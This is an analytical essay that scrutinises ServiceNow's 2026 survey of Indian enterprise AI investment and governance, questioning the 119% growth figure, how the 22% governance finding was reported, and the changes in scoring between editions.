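# Indian enterprise AI investment and AI governance: the ServiceNow report of September 2026 and the evidence around it

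## What the report announced, who paid for it and whom it asked

ServiceNow is an American software company. Large organisations use its products to route work such as IT faults, staff requests and customer complaints between departments, and the company now also sells tools for supervising AI. Since 2024 it has published the Enterprise AI Maturity Index, a yearly survey of senior managers about how their organisations use AI. Researchers turn the answers into a score from 0 to 100. The worldwide results for 2026 came out in June, and on 8 September ServiceNow released the results for India. The main findings in ServiceNow's *India's enterprise AI investment surges 119%* (2026) are these:

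- AI investment by Indian enterprises grew 119% in a year, against 110% worldwide.
- 22% of them have processes for AI testing, auditing and risk assessment.
- AI takes 16.6% of the average IT budget, and ServiceNow projects 21.3% by 2027.
- 54% are deploying AI agents.
- 11% have moved to autonomous workflows.
- India's AI governance score is 55 out of 100.

In the India release, ServiceNow interprets the gap between the 54% and the 11% as "clear caution about where AI should be allowed to act independently", citing respondents' worries about transparency and misinformation (60%), regulatory complexity (55%), and data privacy and security (50%). But naming data privacy as a concern does not show that privacy is why a company stopped at single agents. ServiceNow's *New research* (Struble, 2026), which covered the worldwide results in June, attributed the same gap to companies fitting AI into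 old infrastructure instead of building infrastructure for it. Both explanations could be true, but the percentages alone cannot establish why companies stopped where they did.

### The terms, applied to one bank

Business writers use most of the words in that list loosely, so it helps to define them with a single hypothetical example, an Indian bank that starts using an AI assistant for loan applications.

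The bank's AI investment is what it spends on the assistant from its own budget, which might include the software licence, computing and the staff who connect the assistant to the bank's records. ServiceNow variously calls this "investment", "spending" or "budgets". The 119% excludes private AI investment, such as money that a venture fund puts into the start-up behind the assistant. If the bank spends 1 billion rupees a year on information technology and 166 million of that on AI, its AI share of the IT budget is 16.6%, the Indian average.

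AI governance means the rules, roles and checks the bank uses to decide what the assistant may do and to find out what it does. One rule might be that a loan officer has to sign any refusal the assistant recommends. One role might be a named manager who is accountable for the assistant's mistakes.

The checks include risk assessment, testing and auditing. In a risk assessment, someone at the bank writes down what harm the assistant could do (such as turning away creditworthy people from one district or leaking salary slips), how likely each harm is and whether the bank can accept it. Before launch, and ideally after every update, staff test the assistant on a thousand old applications whose outcomes they already know and count the errors. Later, auditors from outside the project use the records to compare what happened with the bank's own policy and the law. They might find that the assistant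 performs well but that loan officers have been signing its refusals without reading them, which testing would not have revealed.

At first the assistant only summarises an application for the officer. It becomes an AI agent once it acts in other software by itself, for example by fetching the credit report, noticing that a salary slip is missing and emailing the applicant. ServiceNow's *Singapore agentic AI adoption doubled in 2026* (2026) defines agentic tools as those that can take actions "without human input at each step". A bank can use many agents without having an autonomous workflow, in which agents carry out the whole process from application to payout and the officer steps in only when something looks odd.

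The checks matter more as the chain gets longer, because a misread salary slip can then affect the credit decision and the contract without anyone catching the error. *Enterprise AI Maturity Index 2025* (Kotu, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about errors that cascade from one agent through a company's operations. It was written for ServiceNow, but the argument holds regardless of its source.

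### Whom ThoughtLab asked

The research firm ThoughtLab carried out the 2026 survey. ServiceNow's India release calls this a partnership. Its German release, *Die KI-Welle rollt* (2026), states more plainly that ThoughtLab did the study on ServiceNow's behalf, as does the trade site Compare the Cloud. ServiceNow was therefore both the client and the publisher.

ThoughtLab surveyed 4,500 senior leaders, including 350 in India, across 19 countries and 12 industries. It scored their organisations on seven pillars: vision and leadership, management and culture, data modernisation, governance, talent and skills, AI-enabled workflows, and value creation. For the first time, the survey also included 2,000 ordinary employees, though ServiceNow mentions only leaders when describing the Indian sample.

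Each leader answered for a whole organisation, and ServiceNow describes no check of the answers against budgets or audit files. The 22% comes to about 77 people. If ThoughtLab had drawn the 350 at random from all Indian enterprises, that percentage would have a margin of error of about four percentage points either way; without a random draw, even that margin is unreliable. The same study also gives some reason to suspect that leaders view their own organisations too favourably. *Enterprise AI Maturity Index 2026* (2026), ServiceNow's page of worldwide results, reports that 53% of employees are unimpressed by how their leaders handle AI, and that the gap between what leaders believe about readiness and what their teams experience is growing.

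ServiceNow offers a longer global report and an India data sheet for download. The PDF of the ServiceNow release calls the data sheet the "Singapore fact sheet", apparently a leftover from the Singapore announcement three weeks earlier, but the file's name has India in it. ServiceNow's press releases and web pages do not state how ThoughtLab recruited its respondents, what sizes of company they came from, whether companies without AI could take part, or how the questions were worded. Earlier editions offer clues on all four, though ThoughtLab may have used different methods this time.

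Solis's *ServiceNow AI Maturity Index* summarises a conversation with Dave Wright, ServiceNow's chief innovation officer, at a company conference in 2025. The interviewer asked whether the surveyed companies were all ServiceNow customers or a broader group, and Wright confirmed that they included customers. The summary doesn't give the share. If it was large, the sample would lean towards companies that already buy workflow software and probably AI, and those companies may well spend on AI and govern it differently from the rest.

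ServiceNow's *Enterprise AI Maturity Index 2024* (2024) reports that respondents to the first edition worked for organisations with an average revenue of $645 million. A few very large organisations can raise an average, but this was still a survey of big organisations, so "Indian enterprises" in the 2026 headlines very likely refers to a much narrower group than Indian businesses as a whole. The term may also include public bodies, since governments made up 476 of the 4,473 respondents worldwide in 2025.

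The first edition, Oxford Economics' *Enterprise AI Maturity Index 2024* (2024), surveyed only executives at organisations that use AI. If ThoughtLab kept that filter in 2026, the 22% is a share of companies that use AI. If it dropped the filter, some of the other 78% may have no AI to test, and their lack of an audit process would not be a failing. In the Singapore release, ServiceNow puts 11% of organisations worldwide in a group with no progress on "advanced AI adoption", but that group could include companies with simple AI tools as well as companies with none.

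The wording of the questions matters most for the 22%. ServiceNow printed some of its 2024 questions. One asked how much progress the organisation had made in establishing a data governance framework for AI, and the chart counted only those who answered "significant progress". If ThoughtLab counted the Indian 22% in the same way, many of the remaining companies could have made some progress. ServiceNow has described what looks like a single 2026 item in several ways. In India it is "AI testing, auditing and risk-assessment processes"; in Singapore, "formal processes" for testing, auditing and managing AI risk; and in ServiceNow's *Australia's AI investment surges, yet governance is holding productivity back* (2026), "AI testing or auditing processes". A bank that tests its loan assistant but never audits it would count under the Australian wording but not under a strict reading of the Indian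 one.

### Why the three editions do not make a trend

The average score worldwide was 44 in 2024, 35 in 2025 and 51 in 2026. ServiceNow treats this as a dip and a recovery, but much else changed between the second and third editions.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research firm | Oxford Economics | Oxford Economics | ThoughtLab |
| Executives surveyed | 4,470 | 4,473 | 4,500 |
| Respondents in India | not stated | 511 | 350 |
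| Pillars | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Average score | 44 | 35 | 51 |
| Pacesetters | score of 50 or more | 18.2% of respondents | 21% of organisations |

Oxford Economics, an economic forecasting and consulting firm, explained its scoring. It grouped the survey questions into five pillars, then ran a principal component analysis within each. This statistical method looks for the weighted sum of the answers on which respondents differ most. In its simplest form, if a company's answers to the questions in one pillar are x₁ to xₙ, its raw score is

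z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where the method picks the weights w, under a fixed limit on their overall size, so that z varies as much as possible across the respondents. Oxford Economics then put the pillar scores on a scale from 0 to 100 and took their plain average.

Kotu and colleagues call the result an objective representation because nobody chooses the weights within a pillar by hand. That is fair within a single year, but the weights are calculated from the data. If the researchers recalculate them for new respondents or new questions, two companies with identical practices can get different scores in different years. So even the fall from 44 to 35, where the firm and the number of pillars stayed the same, needs some care to interpret.

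The 2026 edition added a management and culture pillar and a data modernisation pillar, neither of which has a clear predecessor. If the bank scored 40 on each of the five old pillars and 60 on both new ones, adding the new pillars with equal weights would raise its average from 40 to almost 46, even though nothing at the bank had changed. The releases don't make clear whether ThoughtLab used equal weights, or principal component analysis at all. In them, ServiceNow mentions only "a proprietary indexing model".

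The scores themselves also make the trend hard to believe. In 2025 fewer than 1% of organisations scored above 50, and the highest score among all 4,473 was 57.9. A year later the average was 51. Taken at face value, this means the average organisation in 2026 would have ranked in about the top 1% a year earlier. Over the same year, according to Struble, the share of organisations that had integrated AI across functions fell from 30% to 16%, though that question may have changed too.

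ServiceNow believes organisations used the bad year to repair their foundations. "The recovery is structural," it wrote of Singapore, whose score rose from 34 to 53. Germany rose from 34 to 52, and Australia gained 15 points to reach 51. AI improved a great deal in that time, and companies everywhere may have improved with it. But a change in how the score is measured could also have raised every country's score at once, and the published figures are not enough to separate the two explanations. Struble put the three scores under a heading about how the definition of AI maturity has evolved, which comes close to conceding that the measure changed.

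The break matters for India because the two editions describe its AI governance differently. In the 2025 edition, Indian and Australian respondents were the most likely to strongly agree that they had dealt with data governance and security and had written AI-specific policies. In 2026, ServiceNow presents India as having a governance gap. Both findings can be right, since a bank may have had a written AI policy in 2025 and still have no audit process in 2026. They don't show that governance in Indian companies got worse.

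### Who the Pacesetters are

In its India release ServiceNow repeatedly compares the country with "Pacesetters", its name for the organisations that score highest on the index. In practice these are roughly the top fifth in a given year, but the definition has changed. In 2024 a Pacesetter was any organisation with at least 50 points. ServiceNow cannot have used that rule in 2025, when it counted 18.2% of respondents as Pacesetters although hardly any reached 50. The Pacesetters' average score had dropped from 54 to 44, according to ServiceNow's *Enterprise AI Maturity Index 2025* (2025). India had the largest share of Pacesetters of any country that year, 31%. In 2026 Pacesetters are 21% of organisations worldwide and 23% in the Asia-Pacific region, and ServiceNow gives no cut-off score in its releases or on its web pages.

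ServiceNow compares India's average governance score of 55 with the 78 scored by its Asia-Pacific Pacesetters, a group picked for high overall scores. Governance is one of the pillars of the overall score, so such a group will tend to do well on it. Some gap would therefore appear in any country, including one whose companies govern AI very well by other standards. In the same release, Kulmeet Bawa, who runs ServiceNow in India, calls these regional high scorers "the world's AI leaders".

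ServiceNow also uses the word "Pacesetters" in its marketing. In *5 ways AI innovation leaders beat the competition*, it congratulates four award-winning customers, including the bank Standard Chartered, and calls them proof of what Pacesetters are. The Singapore release also presents Standard Chartered as an example of AI done properly.

### What ServiceNow has to gain

ServiceNow describes itself at the end of the India release as "the AI control tower for business reinvention". It also sells a product called AI Control Tower, which manages AI agents from different vendors in one place. On its page of worldwide results, ServiceNow reports gaps in data, agents, workflows and governance that closely match the problems this product is meant to solve. It advises leaders to close the gaps by running everything on one AI platform, which it calls a "control tower".

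ServiceNow wants to grow in India. In May, *Why ServiceNow Sees India As A Major Growth Engine* (Tokale, 2026) reported that Amit Zavery, ServiceNow's president and chief product officer, was highly optimistic about growth there. According to the September release, only 18% of Indian organisations had replaced fragmented older systems with an integrated platform. Four weeks later ServiceNow launched two products, AI Workflow Factory and Autonomous Engineer. Rediff's *ServiceNow Launches AI Workflow Factory To Boost Enterprise Efficiency* (2026) describes them as closing the execution gaps that such older systems cause. The only person from outside ServiceNow quoted in the India release is a partner at Deloitte India, and Deloitte was a ServiceNow Partner of the Year for 2026 in three categories. The Australian release presents the Salvation Army as an example of good governance, and the example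 concerns an assistant from ServiceNow.

The sponsor's interest in the results does not mean that anyone tampered with the answers. A separate firm ran the study, and the sponsor's interest cannot change an answer once the question is set and a manager has responded. A company that sells governance tools also has good reason to know where its customers struggle.

The sponsor's interest can still affect every other stage, because the sponsor helps to decide what counts as maturity, which questions to ask, which groups to compare and which of several hundred results to put in headlines. Kotu and colleagues, for instance, found that 66% of Pacesetters used a "platform approach" to AI, against 46% of others. If the question about platforms also counted towards the score that made them Pacesetters, part of that difference comes from how the group was defined. The description of the method does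 not make clear whether it did.

Some statements that look like findings are arguments. For example, ServiceNow writes in the India release that a company whose workflows are not connected has no "single layer" from which to monitor, audit or govern its AI. No survey answer supports this. It may be a sensible view for a company with hundreds of agents from twenty vendors, but a bank with one loan assistant can audit it from the assistant's own logs, without a platform.

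ServiceNow recommended a platform with central oversight of AI in 2025, when the scores fell, and recommended a platform again in 2026, when they rose by 16 points. Struble wrote that the 2026 rebound "masks a structural problem". ServiceNow's advice probably does not depend much on the scores, since it stayed much the same in both years.

### How the 22% became "AI governance"

The 22% finding concerns testing, auditing and risk assessment, but most of the press coverage described it as being about governance as a whole. The Pioneer ran a story from the Press Trust of India, the country's largest news agency, as *Only 22% Indian firms have AI governance* (2026). Rediff's *Indian Enterprises Boost AI Investment But Face Governance Challenges* (2026) described the 22% as having "adequate governance frameworks". Jha (2026), in *India's Enterprise AI Investment Jumps 119%, Governance Measures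 Lag Behind*, wrote of "proper AI governance systems", and Telangana Today's *India's enterprise AI investment surges 119%* (2026) referred to "AI governance processes". Another agency, IANS (2026), mentioned only the three specific checks.

Reporters had a basis for the wider reading in ServiceNow's own headline, which was that only 22% of Indian enterprises "have the governance to match their AI ambition". The narrower wording appears only in the body of the release. The two claims differ substantially. If the bank has a board-approved AI policy, a responsible manager and a rule that officers sign every refusal, but no set routine for testing, it has AI governance, though perhaps not enough, and falls outside the 22%. An Indian average of 55 out of 100 on the governance pillar would also be hard to explain if 78% of the companies had no governance at all.

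The Press Trust story gave the size of the Indian sample and named ServiceNow as the source, but it did not mention that ServiceNow sells software for governing AI.

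## What a 119% rise in AI investment can mean

Most readers will take ServiceNow's other headline number, the 119% rise in AI investment, to mean that Indian companies together spent a little more than twice as much on AI as they had a year earlier. That reading is very hard to reconcile with the figures ServiceNow publishes for the share of IT budgets that goes to AI.

### The 119% against ServiceNow's own budget shares

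A company's AI spending equals its IT budget multiplied by AI's share of that budget. It follows that

growth factor of AI spending = (new share ÷ old share) × growth factor of the IT budget

where a growth factor is this year's amount divided by last year's. A rise of 119% is a growth factor of 2.19.

ServiceNow's *India’s leap to AI Maturity begins with skills* (2025) reports that AI took 13.5% of Indian technology budgets. In the 2026 edition it took 16.6%, so the share grew by a factor of 1.23. For AI spending to rise by 119%, a factor of 2.19, technology budgets would have had to grow by a factor of about 1.78 (2.19 ÷ 1.23), or 78% in one year.

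The same calculation for a single company shows how odd this would be. The bank that spends 1 billion rupees a year on IT, 166 million of it on AI, would have spent about 76 million on AI the year before if its AI spending had just grown by 119%. If that was 13.5% of its IT budget, the whole budget was only about 560 million. The budget would then have grown from 560 million to 1 billion rupees in a year, with most of the increase spent on things other than AI.

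Indian IT budgets seem to be growing quickly, but not nearly that quickly. In *India Enterprise Technology Report 2026*, Nayak, GN and colleagues (2026), consultants at Bain & Company, expected Indian enterprises to raise IT spending by about 6–8% in 2026, against 4–6% for similar companies elsewhere. They based their growth estimate on a November 2025 survey of Indian heads of IT. With 6–8% budget growth and ServiceNow's two shares, the formula gives AI spending growth of about 30–33%.

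In Bain's estimate, Nayak and colleagues describe the 6–8% in one place as growth in IT spending and in another as growth in technology spending "as a percentage of revenue". If they meant the second literally, and revenues also grew by, say, 10%, IT spending would rise by 17–19% and AI spending by 43–46%. More than 70% of the heads of IT planned increases of between 5% and 20%. Even if every company in India had raised its IT spending by 20%, AI spending would have grown by 48%, well under half the growth ServiceNow reported.

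### How much weight the check can bear

The two shares come from different survey firms, and nothing suggests that ThoughtLab surveyed the same companies as Oxford Economics. If the 2025 group happened to contain heavier users of AI, then 13.5% is too high a starting point for the 2026 group. But with IT budgets up 7%, a 119% rise in AI investment would bring AI's share to 16.6% only if that share started at about 8%, far below 13.5%.

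ServiceNow also changed its wording, from "tech budgets" in 2025 to "IT budget" in 2026. A tech budget might be broader and include, for instance, factory control systems. If so, AI spending in 2025 would have been more than 13.5% of the IT budget, and the share would have risen by less than it seems, which would make the puzzle slightly worse. The periods don't match exactly either, since Bain's estimate covers calendar 2026 and ServiceNow doesn't specify the twelve months in which the 119% rise occurred.

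The largest uncertainty is probably what counts as AI spending. Nayak and colleagues found that about 40% of Indian technology budgets goes to change projects rather than keeping existing systems running, and that AI takes 15% to 25% of that 40%, depending on the industry. AI projects therefore make up roughly 6–10% of technology spending. That figure excludes the running costs of AI already in use, which may explain some of the gap with ServiceNow's 16.6%. Still, two surveys of the same country in the same year can differ by a factor of about two on AI's share of the budget, and Oxford Economics and ThoughtLab may also have defined AI spending differently from each other.

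The 30–33% figure is a rough estimate based on some uncertain inputs. If it were the only evidence, one could attribute the whole mismatch to the change of survey firm.

### The same mismatch inside one survey

ServiceNow's Singapore release allows a cleaner test because both budget shares and the growth rate come from the 2026 edition. ServiceNow reported that Singapore's organisations projected a further 83% rise in AI spending next year, and that AI's share of their IT budgets would rise from 15.4% to approximately 20% by 2027. It also gave the equivalent global figures.

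| | AI share now | AI share later | Rise in AI spending | Rise in IT budgets needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, past year | 13.5% (2025 edition) | 16.6% | 119% | 78% |
| Singapore, forecast | 15.4% | about 20% | 83% | about 41% |
| Worldwide, forecast | 15.8% | about 20% | 81% | about 43% |

The Singapore leaders expected AI to take approximately 20% of IT budgets next year. Even if rounding means the share could be anywhere from 19.5% to 20.5%, IT budgets there would have to grow by between 37% and 45% to fit with an 83% rise in AI spending. If IT budgets grew by only 5%, AI would take almost 27% of them.

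"Next year" and "by 2027" could refer to different financial years, which would make the comparison slightly less exact. But a change of sample or survey firm can't explain the discrepancy. ServiceNow's growth figures seem more likely to measure something other than the growth of a total.

### An average of rises is a different thing from a rise in the total

The likeliest explanation is that ThoughtLab asked each leader how much their own organisation's AI spending had risen and then averaged the answers. Three firms are enough to show how far such an average can move away from the total:

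| | AI spending last year | AI spending this year | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 10 | 50 | 400% |
| Firm B | 1,000 | 1,100 | 10% |
| Firm C | 500 | 500 | 0% |
| Total | 1,510 | 1,650 | 9% |

The average of the three firms' rises is (400 + 10 + 0) ÷ 3, or 137%, while their total spending on AI has gone up by 9%. Both numbers are correct, but the headline "AI investment up 137%" could mislead readers about total spending without being strictly false.

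In general, if company i's spending rose by gᵢ and the company accounted for a share sᵢ of everybody's AI spending last year, then

average rise = (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) ÷ n

rise in the total = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + … + sₙgₙ

The first formula gives every company the same weight, and the second weights each by its spending the year before. The first gives a higher figure whenever the companies that spent least grew fastest. That is to be expected with a new technology, since a firm that paid for one pilot last year can triple its spending by paying for three this year.

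The effect doesn't depend on extreme cases like Firm A. A survey firm might well exclude such answers, as Nayak and colleagues excluded outliers before they averaged the growth in Indian technology budgets. Suppose that all companies have IT budgets of the same size. Half of them spend 2% of their budget on AI and then triple their AI spending, while the other half spend 25% and raise their AI spending by a fifth. The average rise is 110%. If IT budgets meanwhile grow by 7%, the average AI share goes from 13.5% to 16.8%, and total AI spending rises by 33%. These invented companies come close to ServiceNow's worldwide growth figure, both of its Indian budget shares and the estimate from Bain's data. The example doesn't prove that Indian companies fall into two such groups, but it shows that ServiceNow's growth figure and its budget shares could all be accurate.

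ServiceNow's wording doesn't settle whether the 119% is the growth in total spending or an average of companies' individual rises. In its India release, ServiceNow wrote that "Enterprise AI investment grew 119% in a single year", which reads like a statement about a total. So does the remark on its page of worldwide results that spending more than doubled. In the Australian release, ServiceNow wrote that organisations there had more than doubled their AI spending, which could describe either their combined spending or the typical organisation's. The German release comes closest to describing an average of rises. In it, ServiceNow reported that AI spending rose by 118% "im Durchschnitt", or on average. But this is ambiguous too, because the average amount spent per company grows at the same rate as the total. The wording points towards a total, but the arithmetic points more strongly towards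 an average of rises. ThoughtLab could settle the question by explaining how it calculated the figure.

### Two other ways to reconcile the figures

Companies may pay for much of their AI from outside the IT budget. For example, a marketing department might buy its own subscriptions, the personnel department might pay for training, and a consultant's fee might be recorded under "professional services". Total AI spending could therefore double while AI's share of the IT budget rose only modestly.

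*As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026), from Boston Consulting Group (BCG), gives some independent support for a doubling of this kind. BCG asked 2,360 executives in several countries, including India, how much they expected to invest in AI in 2026. Their answers came to about 1.7% of revenue, up from about 0.8% in 2025. That share grew by a factor of 2.1, almost the same as ServiceNow's worldwide figure. BCG compared levels of spending from one survey to the next, so a few tiny budgets that grew fivefold would hardly change its result. It also counted everything a company needs to benefit from AI, including data work, training and outside partners.

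BCG's result is the best reason to think AI investment may really have doubled, but it has weaknesses. It describes what executives expected to spend in the year ahead, the two surveys had different respondents, and BCG, like ServiceNow, sells help with AI. The two firms' estimates of AI spending are also hard to reconcile. In ServiceNow's 2024 edition, the average organisation spent $8.7 million on AI, or 1.3% of its $645 million revenue. BCG found about 0.6% for the same year, despite using a broader definition. BCG's companies may be larger, but the executives BCG and ServiceNow surveyed may also have counted quite different things as AI spending.

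For India, AI spending outside the IT budget would also have to be large and grow very fast. Suppose a company with an IT budget of 100 spent 13.5 of it on AI and another 13.5 on AI outside that budget. A year later, the IT budget is 107, and 16.6% of it, or about 17.8, goes to AI. For the company's total AI spending to rise by 119%, from 27 to about 59, the spending outside the IT budget would have to triple, from 13.5 to more than 41.

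It is also possible, but unlikely, that 119 is an index mistakenly reported as a percentage increase. If last year were set at 100, the rise would be 19%, which fits the budget shares much better. All the country figures that ServiceNow has published for the past year are a little above 100, as they would be on such an index. But the 83% forecast for Singapore can't be an index of that kind, because it would mean a fall, and ServiceNow calls it an increase. Struble, who works on the research at ServiceNow, also wrote that spending had doubled.

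For India, the evidence supports a rise of perhaps a third to a half in the AI spending that goes through IT budgets. A doubling of all AI spending remains possible if much of it happens outside those budgets.

### A sharp break with earlier editions

Growth above 100% is new in this survey. ServiceNow's 2024 edition reported that 79% of organisations worldwide had increased their AI investment, by 8.7% on average, and that 81% planned to increase it by about 9% over the following year. A year later, Kotu and colleagues found that executives expected growth of about 8.6% in the next fiscal year. The 2026 edition, which covers roughly that fiscal year, reports growth of 110%.

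The worldwide budget shares make a thirteenfold gap between forecast and outcome hard to accept, although forecasts can be badly wrong and companies may have spent far more on AI agents than anyone had planned in early 2025. AI took 15% of technology budgets in the 2024 edition and 15.8% in the 2026 edition. If total AI spending had grown by 110% in the last of those years while IT budgets grew by 5%, AI's share in 2025 would have been only 7.9%. The share would have had to fall by almost half in one year and double in the next.

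AI's share of technology budgets did fall in 2025, at least in Asia, but by much less. TechNode Global, a technology news site, reported from the 2025 edition that the share had dropped by 4% in Singapore, 3.3% in Japan, 3% in Australia and 2.1% in India. It isn't clear whether these are percentages or percentage points. If they are points, India's share fell from 15.6% to 13.5% and then rose to 16.6%, a net gain of one point over two years, and much of the latest surge only reversed the earlier fall. If they are percentages, India's share had barely changed before 2026.

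AI spending can rise while its share of the IT budget falls, if the rest of the budget grows faster. TechNode Global was therefore wrong to infer from the falls that most organisations were cutting their AI budgets. ServiceNow's Indian release that summer had a heading about "increased investments", and both accounts could be right.

The older growth figures may be the faulty ones. Some of the 2024 results suggest that respondents chose from bands, the highest being "over 15%". ServiceNow reported, for example, that 22% expected AI's share of the technology budget to rise by more than 15%. If the question about growth in AI investment used the same bands, its average could not have been much above 15%, however fast investment was growing. A new questionnaire without that ceiling could then raise the average from 8.7% to 110% even if actual growth had not changed. Either way, the two figures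 should not be plotted on the same chart.

### India's nine-point lead

ServiceNow began its India release by comparing the country's 119% rise in AI investment with the worldwide rise of 110%. Figures for six other countries put India's lead in context. Three come from ServiceNow's releases, those for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates come from Middle East AI News, and Britain's appears in both ITPro's *UK firms still can't master the basics* and Compare the Cloud's *UK AI Spending Rose 102% Last Year*.

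| Country or region | Rise in AI spending | Leaders surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 124% | 100 |
| India | 119% | 350 |
| Germany | 118% | 250 |
| Australia | 115% | 350 |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 113% | not stated |
| Worldwide | 110% | 4,500 |
| Singapore | 108% | 200 |
| United Arab Emirates | 105% | 100 |
| United Kingdom | 102% | 250 |

India is near the top of this group, behind Saudi Arabia and almost level with Germany. The nine-point gap between the Indian and worldwide rates makes only a small difference to spending. A company that spent 100 on AI last year would now spend 219 at the Indian rate and 210 at the worldwide rate, a difference of about 4%.

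Chance alone could produce a gap of that size. The likelihood depends on how much individual companies differ, and ServiceNow's releases don't include a measure of this. In the invented example above, where half the companies grew by 200% and half by 20%, the standard deviation (the usual measure of how far single answers lie from their average) is 90 percentage points. A random sample of 350 such companies would have a margin of error of about nine points either way, and a sample of 100 would have a margin of about 18. India's lead over the world would be within the first margin, and Saudi Arabia's lead would be within the second.

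The country results range only from 102% to 124%. If a few firms with tiny budgets and enormous growth had dominated the averages, samples this small should have produced much more varied results. Probably ThoughtLab removed extreme answers, or it asked firms to choose from bands of growth, or growth really was similar everywhere. None of these explanations would give much reason to single out India.

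The budget shares are a better basis for comparing countries because a few small, fast-growing spenders distort them less. Indian leaders report giving AI 16.6% of their IT budgets, slightly more than the 15.8% reported worldwide and the 15.4% in Singapore. The projected shares for 2027 are 21.3% in India and about 20% both worldwide and in Singapore.

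## What the 22% figure measures and how other countries compare

The 22% figure is the share of Indian organisations that say they have processes for AI testing, auditing and risk assessment. It does not measure how often staff use those processes, how many AI systems they cover or what happens when a system fails. A bank that tests one of its thirty AI systems once a year could truthfully answer yes.

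In its Australian release, ServiceNow reported that 23% of organisations there had testing or auditing processes, under a heading that ended "one in four AI outputs verified". But the 23% is a share of organisations, not of AI outputs. One of those organisations might check every output and another only one in ten thousand.

### What a company outside the 22% may still have

The other 78% is about 273 of the 350 Indian respondents. Some of their organisations may have no controls on AI, but many probably have some. Besides a written policy and a responsible manager, the bank with the loan assistant might have a committee that approves every AI project before anyone buys software. It might have access rules that stop the assistant from opening the accounts of people who haven't applied for a loan. Its security team might try to break into the assistant, as it does with all the bank's software,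 and its auditors might check a sample of loans every quarter, regardless of who or what recommended them. A manager who thinks of these as normal banking controls could easily say that the bank has no AI testing, auditing and risk-assessment processes.

Such controls don't replace testing. If the assistant turns away creditworthy people from one district, a test on old applications with known outcomes might reveal it, but the access rules and the attempted break-in won't.

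The 2026 index has a separate item on systems for managing governance and compliance. ServiceNow doesn't describe these systems in detail, but one could be a central register that lists each AI tool with its owner, approvals and applicable rules. Worldwide, ServiceNow found that 26% of organisations had such systems and 20% had testing processes. In Australia, testing or auditing processes were more common (23%) than systems to manage and track governance and compliance (17%). So at least 6% of organisations worldwide have such a system but no testing processes, and at least 6% of Australian organisations have testing or auditing processes but no such system.

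Struble reported that 69% of Pacesetters build trust and transparency into AI processes from the outset, against 16% of other organisations. Since Pacesetters are 21% of the sample, about 27% of all organisations surveyed do so.

ServiceNow's India release does not include either of these other two results for India. The worldwide figure to compare with India's 22% is 20%, which ServiceNow gives in its Singapore release for testing, auditing and managing AI risk. The worldwide page has "Only 26%" under "Governance Gap", but that figure is about management systems. Comparing it with the 22% would misleadingly make India look four points worse than the world.

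### India against other countries

India is therefore two points above the worldwide figure on the very item that its headline presents as a weakness. ServiceNow left this comparison out of the India release, although it opened the same release by comparing India's investment growth with the worldwide rate. Five countries' results on what appears to be the same item, apart from the differences in wording, are available:

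| | Leaders surveyed | Have testing, auditing and risk processes | Difference from India, in points | Margin of error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 200 | 28% | +6 | 7.6 |
| Australia | 350 | 23% | +1 | 6.2 |
| India | 350 | 22% | | |
| United Kingdom | 250 | 20% | −2 | 6.6 |
| Germany | 250 | 16% | −6 | 6.3 |
| Worldwide | 4,500 | 20% | −2 | 4.2 |

The British figure comes from ITPro and the German one from ServiceNow's German release. The margins are what one would calculate if ThoughtLab had picked its respondents at random. For a single country, where p is the share that answered yes and n the number of respondents, the usual formula is

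margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

With p = 0.22 and n = 350, this gives 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points. The 77 Indian leaders who answered yes could then stand for a true share anywhere between about 18% and 26%. A comparison of two countries has to allow for chance in both samples:

margin of the difference = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n₂)

If two countries had the same true share, random samples would differ by more than this margin only about one time in twenty. This is the usual 5% significance test, and none of India's differences from the other countries passes it. Singapore's six-point lead is well within the margin of 7.6 points. The difference between India and Germany is close enough to the margin that rounding could affect the result. If 78 Indian and 39 German leaders had answered yes, the published percentages would still be 22% and 16%, but the difference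 would just pass the test.

The survey can detect larger differences, such as the 12-point gap between Singapore and Germany, which has a margin of error of 7.7 points. India is somewhere in the middle, and its exact rank means very little.

The real uncertainty is larger than these margins, which cover only random sampling error. The mix of industries could also matter a good deal. In the German release, ServiceNow says governance is increasingly integral to introducing AI in heavily regulated industries such as finance and public administration. If Singapore's 200 respondents included proportionally more banks than India's 350, Singapore could come out ahead even if banks in the two countries tested their AI equally often. None of the releases breaks down a country's respondents by industry.

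Several Indian headlines nevertheless had AI governance "lagging". If that means lagging behind other countries, the survey doesn't support it.

### The score of 55 and the score of 78

In the India release's only governance comparison, India scored 55 out of 100 and the Asia-Pacific Pacesetters scored 78. Kulmeet Bawa of ServiceNow India called the 23-point gap "not a story about falling behind" but "an instruction" to build governance now.

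Most of that gap probably comes from how Pacesetters are selected. They are the organisations that scored above 60 on the index, a cut-off that is missing from ServiceNow's releases but given by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Inside ServiceNow's AIQ data, the widest gap between AI leaders and laggards*. Worldwide, Pacesetters average 74 on the whole index, against 45 for other organisations and 51 for all organisations together. The average organisation is therefore 23 points behind the Pacesetters overall, and India is also 23 points behind the regional Pacesetters on governance. The two gaps aren't strictly comparable, because one concerns the whole index and the other a single pillar, but one would expect a gap of this size between any ordinary group of companies and the best fifth.

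The regional Pacesetters presumably include some Indian companies. If 23% of Indian organisations were Pacesetters, as in the region as a whole, and they also averaged 78 on governance, the other Indian organisations would average about 48. India's score of 55 would then combine a strong group and a much weaker one, as is presumably true of other countries' scores.

It would be fairer to compare India's governance score of 55 with the worldwide average. ServiceNow doesn't give that average in its releases or on its web pages, but according to Struble, the averages for the seven pillars ranged from 40, for AI-enabled workflows, to 57, for vision and leadership. The governance average must fall within that range, so India's score is at most two points below the worldwide average and may be well above it.

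A rough estimate is possible if ThoughtLab gave the seven pillars equal weight, as Oxford Economics did with the five pillars in 2024. The seven averages would then add up to 7 × 51, or 357. Taking away the highest and the lowest leaves 260 for the other five, so

average of the remaining pillars = (357 − 57 − 40) ÷ 5 = 52

Governance is one of those five. It may not be typical of them, but 52 is a reasonable guess for India's governance figure, which would put India about three points above the global figure.

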